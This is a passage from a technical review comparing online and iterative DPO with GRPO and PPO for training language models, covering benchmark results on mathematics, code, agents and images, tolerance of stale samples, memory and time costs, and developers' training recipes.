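| Training | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
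| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 |
| Rejection sampling with clipping | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

Iterative DPO came last, 3.7 points behind PPO and 7.5 behind GRPO. Even rejection sampling, which learns nothing from wrong answers, did better.

Most of DPO's deficit comes from Minerva Math, though, and the DPO loss may not be the cause. In the February project, rejection sampling scored 77.6% on MATH500, 30.5% on Minerva Math and 38.7% on OlympiadBench. In April its Minerva score was ten points higher, while the other two were almost the same. The April run used the same training package as PPO and GRPO, whereas DPO still used the February project's code, and DPO's Minerva score hardly changed. The older setup may therefore have held DPO back on this test. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, DPO trailed PPO by an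 average of 1.4 points and GRPO by 4.1.

The April result also does not independently confirm the February one, and together they are little more than one test of iterative DPO on one base model. The two teams overlapped and used the same DPO code, and their DPO scores differ by at most 1.4 points on the three shared tests.

### Why GRPO might have led

Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one step at a time to find out why GRPO outperforms it, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The biggest improvement came from dropping prompts where every response was wrong. On such a prompt, Reinforce makes all the responses less likely and has no correct one to make more likely. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation added little.

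This can't explain why GRPO beat DPO, because neither method learns anything from such prompts.

Clipping is a more plausible cause. Rejection sampling gained 3.8 points when Xiong and colleagues added both the probability ratio and clipping, but adding the ratio alone made it worse. They think a few very large ratios destabilized training without clipping. DPO has no token-level clipping either, which could hurt when training makes many updates on the same batch of responses, as in iterative DPO. The lack of clipping would matter much less in Meta's online runs, where GRPO's clipping never took effect.

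Generating new responses from the latest model too rarely may be another cause. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested this with rejection sampling. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher on test problems than a single round of rejection sampling. Running three rounds, each with responses from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap (uncertainty range 0.2 to 6.2). The extra rounds brought almost no gain on problems from outside the training distribution.

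Staler responses do not explain all of the remaining 7.7-point gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, but it also learned from wrong responses and used more samples and a higher learning rate. Iterative DPO also learns from wrong responses, so it might close more of the gap in three rounds. In Meta's mathematics runs, DPO did as well with new responses every 100 updates as at every update, which suggests that constant refreshing is unnecessary.

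Results are mixed when DPO's training pairs are never refreshed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared standard GRPO with DPO on pairs sampled once, before training. Both started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, GRPO led 58.0% to 49.1% with 1.5 billion parameters, but DPO led 34.0% to 32.5% with 0.5 billion. On the harder MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, and GRPO came fourth. The study has no GRPO runs on larger models.

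### What gains on Qwen models measure

Reported starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B vary widely, which makes all results from this model harder to interpret. Before training, it scored 41.3% on MATH500 according to Xiong and colleagues, 52.4% on RLHFlow's model card and 65.4% in the same group's code repository. The weights were the same, so the 24-point range must come from differences in prompting, sampling or grading. Part of the improvement after training may therefore come from the model learning to present answers in the format the test requires.

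In a more extreme example from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 62.9% of GSM8K problems when the grader searched its output flexibly for an answer, but only 10.7% when the answer had to follow a strict format. The paper suggests that the choice of algorithm matters most on tests where format counts, which would explain why the large differences on GSM8K disappeared on MATH.

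Qwen2.5-Math's original training data may also have included the test problems. MATH500 comes from a dataset published in 2021, and AIME 2024 took place several months before Alibaba released the model. If the data included the solutions too, further training may only need to make the model reproduce them, and many different methods could do that.

Contamination would raise the scores of DPO, PPO and GRPO alike, so it doesn't obviously favor one of them, but it does make a tie less informative. In the February and April tables, all five models trained directly from the base with DPO, PPO or GRPO scored between 76% and 82% on MATH500. These similar scores are weak evidence that the methods teach new mathematics equally well.

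The tie Meta found is more convincing in this respect because Meta trained a Llama model. Xiong and colleagues also trained a Llama model, but not with DPO.

### Code

The best-known evidence against DPO on code is still Xu and colleagues' 2024 tests on APPS and CodeContests, where iterative DPO made Code Llama worse. Later that year, Miao, Gao and colleagues got better results in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* by taking both responses in each pair from the model itself. Each model wrote eight programs per problem. The team sorted them using unit tests and randomly picked one that passed and one that failed, which produced about 3,000 pairs.

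They then swapped two models' datasets, so that each model trained on the other's programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with many more unit tests.

| Model and source of pairs | MBPP | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, before DPO | 78.3 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| Its own programs | 80.4 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder's programs | 79.9 | 86.0 | 79.9 |
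| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, before DPO | 74.3 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Its own programs | 76.5 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| CodeQwen's programs | 73.5 | 77.4 | 69.5 |

Both models did better when they trained on their own programs, and DeepSeek-Coder got worse on two of these three tests when it trained on CodeQwen's programs. The differences are small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gap of 1.3 points is two problems. Miao and colleagues call training on a model's own programs on-policy, but they collected the programs once, before training, so this was offline DPO. The results show that DPO can improve a code model when the preference pairs suit it.

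They also argued, without running PPO, that it suits code poorly because its usual reward rules are too coarse, giving a program with one syntax error the same penalty as a program full of them. DPO's implicit reward can distinguish between two failing programs, but its training pairs came from the same kind of pass-or-fail check, so it may not rank the failures correctly.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, compared DPO with GRPO for training models to make programs run faster and use less memory. The models rewrote a program several times, receiving its measured running time and memory use after each attempt. DPO's gains soon leveled off, while GRPO's continued. Over these rewrites, the GRPO model's share of correct programs rose from 47% to 62%, and its chance of beating a human submission on efficiency from 31% to 45%.

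The DPO model trained on about 91,000 comparisons of existing solutions and never ran its own code during training. The GRPO model got feedback on programs it had just written. GRPO training also started from a model that had learned to reason before coding from examples by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result shows the value of the whole GRPO recipe, but it can't show whether online DPO would also have leveled off.

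### Tool-using agents and images

DPO has done better in one recent test of agents, where it roughly matched GRPO. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) builds each pair from a single point in an expert's attempt at a task, with the expert's next action as the chosen response and a mistake by the model as the rejected one. On a benchmark where the agent serves a simulated shop customer, this method raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 21.7% to 41.4%. GRPO reached 40.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

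On another benchmark, which tests the use of software tools, GRPO did worse than Agentic-DPO at all three model sizes. The paper attributes this to GRPO's groups of four attempts, which were often all right or all wrong and so gave it nothing to learn from. Agentic-DPO avoids the problem because the expert supplies a good action even when the model never produces one. Plain online DPO would have been limited to the model's own attempts, so this comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform.

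Comparisons on image generation have conflicting results, and most use learned reward models instead of verifiers. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which is not the agent-training method of the same name, compared its version of GRPO with online DPO that collected new images from the latest model every 40 steps. Online DPO beat offline DPO and came second to GRPO. GRPO and online DPO generated the same number of images per prompt, but DPO learned only from the best and worst of them. Training could also collapse when $\beta$ was too small.

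Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* that DPO outperformed GRPO on prompts like those in training. They used Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, as a language model generates text. After three extra rounds with new pairs, DPO scored 55.3 on their main benchmark, up from 38.6 for the untrained model. GRPO scored 51.5 after three extra rounds in which the team updated its reference model. On a benchmark with a different style of prompt, GRPO scored 78.2 and DPO scored 77.5, but the untrained model had already scored 78.0, so neither method generalized much.

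### Whether GRPO can stand in for PPO

Most recent tests compare DPO only with GRPO. Even if DPO matches GRPO, it may not match PPO, because GRPO and PPO often perform differently in direct comparisons.

GRPO seems harder to match than PPO on short mathematical reasoning. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, which allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO beat PPO by 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 1.5 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on a number game and tested them on general reasoning. DAPO, a modified GRPO, did best overall with one of its additions switched off. These results suggest that a method that matches GRPO on short problems would probably match an ordinary PPO run on them too. Zhang and colleagues' PPO run still beat iterative DPO, but they didn't test GRPO.

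Long reasoning can reverse the ranking of PPO and GRPO. PPO has to train its value network to predict the final reward from thousands of tokens away, and poor predictions can make training fail. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) addresses this with VC-PPO, which trains the value network before the policy starts learning. A hundred steps of this pretraining worked best. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO clearly outperformed GRPO, with its largest advantage on AIME.

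GRPO can also be a weak baseline. Deng and colleagues' study of search agents found that plain GRPO never taught a base version of Llama-3.2-3B to use the search tool, and the model averaged 21% on question answering. Adding a term that stabilized training raised the average to 37%, and encouraging the model to search more than once raised it to 43%. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the version of GRPO that scored 58.0% on GSM8K had two closely related methods that scored 39.6% and 5.2% after one pass through the data. The untrained model had scored 31.2%.

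A tie with GRPO is therefore stronger evidence for online DPO when the GRPO run is strong. For long reasoning, online DPO would also have to match a PPO run whose value network works well. Neither Meta's experiment nor the iterative DPO tests on Qwen included such a run with long responses.

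## Stale samples, cost and what developers use

Even when online DPO and GRPO produce equally good models, one may be cheaper to run or less likely to fail. Generating new responses accounts for much of the cost. Developers can reduce it by training on slightly out-of-date samples, so it matters how well each loss works with them.

### Generating and training at the same time

In ordinary online training, the generator and the trainer take turns, so if each has its own GPUs, one set is always idle. Sharing the same GPUs avoids this, but software built for training is slow at generating text. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that a library built for generation was 12 times as fast with a 7-billion-parameter model. Long responses add to the waiting because the trainer can't start until every response in the batch is finished.

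In *asynchronous* training, the generator writes the next batch of responses with the weights it already has while the trainer learns from the last batch. In the simplest version, every response is one update old when the trainer uses it. Looser versions allow responses to be many updates old.

Noukhovitch and colleagues timed the simplest version on GSM8K with online DPO and a 1-billion-parameter model. Generation took 12.2 seconds per step and training took 12.8. Run one after the other, with some overhead, they took 25.5 seconds per step. Running both at once cut each step to 15.1 seconds and the whole run from 218 minutes to 129. Accuracy was 52.2% with fresh samples and 52.6% with samples one update old.

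### Which losses withstand old samples

To test much older samples, the team generated enough responses from the policy for $N$ updates, then carried out all $N$ before generating more. Every sample is fresh when $N=1$, but by the last update at $N=64$ the responses are 63 updates old. The team trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarize forum posts for 256 updates in all, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true measure of quality.

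PPO was the best method at $N=1$ and hardly changed at $N=2$, but its win rate fell as $N$ grew further. Old samples slowed PPO's progress along the trade-off between win rate and drift from the starting model, but didn't change the trade-off itself. They hurt online DPO much less. At $N=4$ it reached a higher win rate than PPO with less drift, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

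Online DPO also had two responses per prompt to learn from, while PPO had one. To check whether this explained the result, the team trained the policy to imitate the better of two responses. That method also performed worse with old samples, so they attribute the result to the contrast between the two responses. The sigmoid in the DPO loss may also help, because it reduces the weight of old pairs that the policy has since learned to rank correctly.

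Larger policies tolerated old samples better, but a larger reward model brought no such benefit. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the $N=64$ run of online DPO ended close to the best result. This fits Meta's later finding that refreshing every 100 updates was enough for DPO on mathematics.

PPO's weakness matters less if samples are only one update old. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B as a chatbot on eight GPUs, and GPT-4o compared its responses with human-written ones:

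| Training | Win rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, taking turns | 57.2% | 213 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 154 |
| PPO, taking turns | 53.0% | 507 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 446 |

Neither method performed much worse with the delay. Online DPO's higher win rate is weak evidence that it is better, because its responses were about 30% longer than PPO's and the two models had similar scores from the reward model. PPO's longer training time is stronger evidence in online DPO's favor. It comes mostly from PPO's value network, which takes time to train and uses memory that could otherwise hold a larger batch.

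### Corrections that let GRPO use older samples

These experiments did not include GRPO, and Meta ran GRPO only on fresh samples. Later work shows that plain GRPO can be fragile. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They refreshed the generator every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates. What mattered was the product of the synchronization interval $s$ and the learning rate $\eta$:

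$$s\,\eta\le1.6\times10^{-6}:\ \text{stable}\qquad\qquad s\,\eta\ge3.2\times10^{-6}:\ \text{collapse}.$$

The product of the refresh interval and the learning rate roughly measures how far the policy can move between refreshes, so a developer who doubles the interval has to halve the learning rate. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three intervals led to collapse after 32 updates. Some runs improved before they failed, so a short test can make an unstable setting look safe.

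Meta's semi-online DPO runs on mathematics used the same learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with intervals of up to 100. The product of learning rate and interval therefore reached $10^{-4}$, about 30 times the level at which GRPO collapsed. But Meta trained a larger model and changed an optimizer setting to make the steps smaller, so the DPO loss may not be the only reason these runs stayed stable. On chat, an interval of 100 was too unstable even with DPO.

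Most corrections for GRPO work on the probability ratio $\rho_t$ from PPO's clipped update. Multiplying each token's contribution by this ratio corrects for its age, but a few huge ratios can then drown out everything else. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this through the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on response $i$. Eight equal weights give an effective sample size of 8. If one weight is 5 and the other seven are 0.1, it is only 1.3, so the update depends almost entirely on one response. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens, and they report stable training with samples 128 updates old.

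Simple clipping is sometimes enough. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes GRPO runs on GSM8K with a model of about 1 billion parameters, in which samples were up to 32 updates old. Each setting had two runs:

| Treatment of old samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples, for comparison | 52.6% |
| Ratio with ordinary clipping | 53.8%, 52.1% |
| One clipped ratio for the whole response | 52.3%, 53.1% |
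| No correction | 48.1%, 49.1% |
| Ratio without clipping | 48.0%, 46.3% |

This seems to conflict with the collapses that Song, Xu and colleagues saw, because their GRPO also used clipping. Their results suggest that a difference in learning rate could explain the discrepancy.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested much staler samples. They trained each model for 4,096 updates but generated new responses only four times, so each batch was used for 1,024 updates. With ordinary clipping, GRPO learned less because the policy had moved so far from the one that generated the samples that clipping blocked many of the updates. When they loosened the clipping to allow ratios of up to 5, the policy learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

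They traced the collapse to wrong responses. Training repeatedly lowers the probability of these responses, until some token is thousands of times less likely than when the policy generated it. The current policy would almost never produce that token, yet GRPO keeps training on everything after it. Clipping doesn't prevent this because it depends only on each token's own probability ratio, not on how unlikely the preceding text has become. Their fix drops a wrong response entirely if any of its tokens has a ratio below a tiny threshold. They call the method that combines this rule with loose clipping μ-GRPO.

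The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with the number of updates per batch of responses in the column headings.

| Model | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 | Hours, GRPO at 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
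| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

Uncorrected GRPO scored 4 to 9 points lower when trained on very old samples, and the correction recovered the whole loss on four of the five models. The scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because the team reported whichever saved version of each model did best on the test problems. That choice would also hide a decline late in training. Still, GRPO with a suitable correction worked with only four rounds of generation, a schedule close to that of iterative DPO.

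Correcting for stale samples doesn't guarantee stable training. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), asynchronous GRPO with a capped ratio and samples at most 10 versions old reached a reward of 0.665 at step 3, then fell to 0.237 by step 6. Old samples can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *BAPO* (2025) reports that the entropy of GRPO's policy fell faster with older samples.

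Online DPO's tolerance of stale samples was a clear advantage over PPO in 2024, but it is a smaller one over GRPO in 2026. Tian and colleagues didn't run online DPO, so their work doesn't show which method would do better with samples of the same age. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) proposes another loss that tolerates old data, for use in asynchronous training, and reports better results with it than with online DPO or Dr. GRPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

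### What one update costs

Memory separates PPO from the other two methods. In a common setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the optimizer stores running averages and a precise copy of the weights. A model that only reads or writes text takes about 2 bytes. For models with 8 billion parameters, leaving out the memory needed to process the text, the requirements in gigabytes are:

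| | Online DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in training | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Value network in training | none | none | 128 |
| Reference model | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Copy of the policy that writes responses | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 176 | 176 | 304 |

With a verifier, none of the three methods needs a reward model. Without a KL penalty, GRPO and PPO don't need a reference model either. Online DPO can also avoid keeping a separate reference model if the trainer refreshes the reference before every update, because the policy and the reference are then the same model.

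Online DPO and GRPO take different amounts of time mainly because they train on different numbers of responses. With eight responses per prompt, both methods generate and score all eight, but online DPO trains on only two. Suppose that generating responses for a batch of prompts takes 20 seconds, and that training takes 5 seconds for each response used per prompt. For tasks where the model has to use tools or wait for a few very slow responses, suppose that generation takes 200 seconds instead.

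| Time per update | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast generation, taking turns | 20 + 10 = 30 s | 20 + 40 = 60 s |
| Fast generation, asynchronous | 20 s | 40 s |
| Slow generation, taking turns | 200 + 10 = 210 s | 200 + 40 = 240 s |
| Slow generation, asynchronous | 200 s | 200 s |

Online DPO takes half as long as GRPO when generation is fast, but saves no time when generation is slow and asynchronous. In the slow case, the training GPUs would be busy 5% of the time with DPO and 20% with GRPO. A developer using DPO could move more of those GPUs to generation, but the gain would be modest.

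Noukhovitch and colleagues compared online DPO with RLOO on GSM8K, in a setup close to the case with fast generation. RLOO is a policy-gradient method whose update on fresh samples is the same as Dr. GRPO's apart from a constant factor. Both methods generated four responses per prompt. RLOO trained on all four and took 385 minutes, while online DPO trained on only the best and worst and took 218 minutes. Online DPO scored 52.2% and RLOO 50.0%, but a gap of about 29 of the 1,319 test problems in single runs is too small to rank them.

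Slow generation is becoming more common. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes figures from a day of training at Microsoft AI, covering a million attempts. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. When attempts take that long, discarding six out of eight wastes a lot of generation time for little saving.

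With a verifier, online DPO can waste fewer responses by sampling fewer per prompt and using more prompts. If a quarter of the policy's answers are correct, eight responses to one prompt include both a correct and an incorrect one 90% of the time, so a trainer that keeps one pair per prompt gets 0.9 pairs on average. Eight responses spread over four prompts, two for each, give 1.5 pairs on average. Extra responses per prompt are more useful with a reward model. When Noukhovitch and colleagues generated four summaries instead of two and trained on the best and worst, the reward gap doubled and they needed only half as many updates, but the policy drifted further from its starting point.

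### What developers use

Few developers have had to choose between online DPO and GRPO for the same job. Most recipes use both kinds of training, one after the other. Meta's Llama 3 models (2024) went through repeated rounds of DPO, with new responses and labels in each round. This iterative DPO corresponds to a large $N$ in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiment.

The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model families Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated these stages for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, running DPO for one pass over a ready-made file of preference pairs and then GRPO for 450 steps. DPO in this recipe is an offline step that takes little compute and prepares the model for reinforcement learning. The order of the stages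 doesn't show whether online DPO could have replaced the reinforcement learning stage.

Mistral used online DPO to train models it released. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in an instruct version and a reasoning version. Mistral trained the instruct models with supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO. For the reasoning models, it added GRPO between those two stages, first on mathematics, code and visual problems and then on general requests, where a language model graded the responses against a checklist.

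Their online DPO departs from the standard recipe. The policy writes two responses, and a reward model reads both and estimates the probability $p$ that a person would prefer the first. The loss uses that probability instead of declaring a winner. In its simplest form, with $\Delta$ as the margin in favor of the first response, this is

$$\mathcal{L}=-p\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

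The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=p$. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy stops widening the margin $\Delta$ at about 4 if $p$ is 60% and at about 29 if $p$ is 95%. A narrow preference therefore has less influence than a clear one, which addresses a weakness of the usual winner-takes-all labels. Mistral's team also counted any response stuck in an endless loop as the loser, a kind of fault that offline DPO can't catch as it arises.

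Mistral's team reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. Adding it after GRPO also brought large gains on chat benchmarks for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models. The smallest model barely improved on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. This shows that online DPO works in a released product and can improve a model after GRPO. But the team didn't test another round of GRPO with the same reward model instead, so the gains may come from the extra training on chat.

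Other open-weight models of 2026 rely on reinforcement learning for long tasks. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) started from Qwen3.8-27B and trained on 1,200 agent tasks, in sessions of up to a million tokens. Training took 18 days on 144 GPUs, or about 52 GPU-hours per task, and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of long tasks, from 5.6% to 12.0%. Few developers will repeat a run this large just to compare loss functions.

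According to Lambert, several leading developers now train a separate specialist for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model. Xiaomi introduced the approach with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. In the merging stage, called *on-policy distillation*, the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities the specialists give to each token. This stage uses fresh samples, as online training does, but also provides feedback on every token, unlike GRPO and online DPO. With this approach, the choice between GRPO and online DPO matters mainly for training the specialists.

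Popularity is weak evidence about which loss is better, because developers also choose based on what their software supports and what their engineers know how to run. Tülu 3's developers, for example, used the one-step asynchronous method from Noukhovitch and colleagues after it became part of their training library. Ease of use could count in favor of online DPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues got it working on GSM8K with almost no tuning, while PPO and RLOO needed more, but Meta's team had to adjust several settings to keep its online DPO runs from collapsing.
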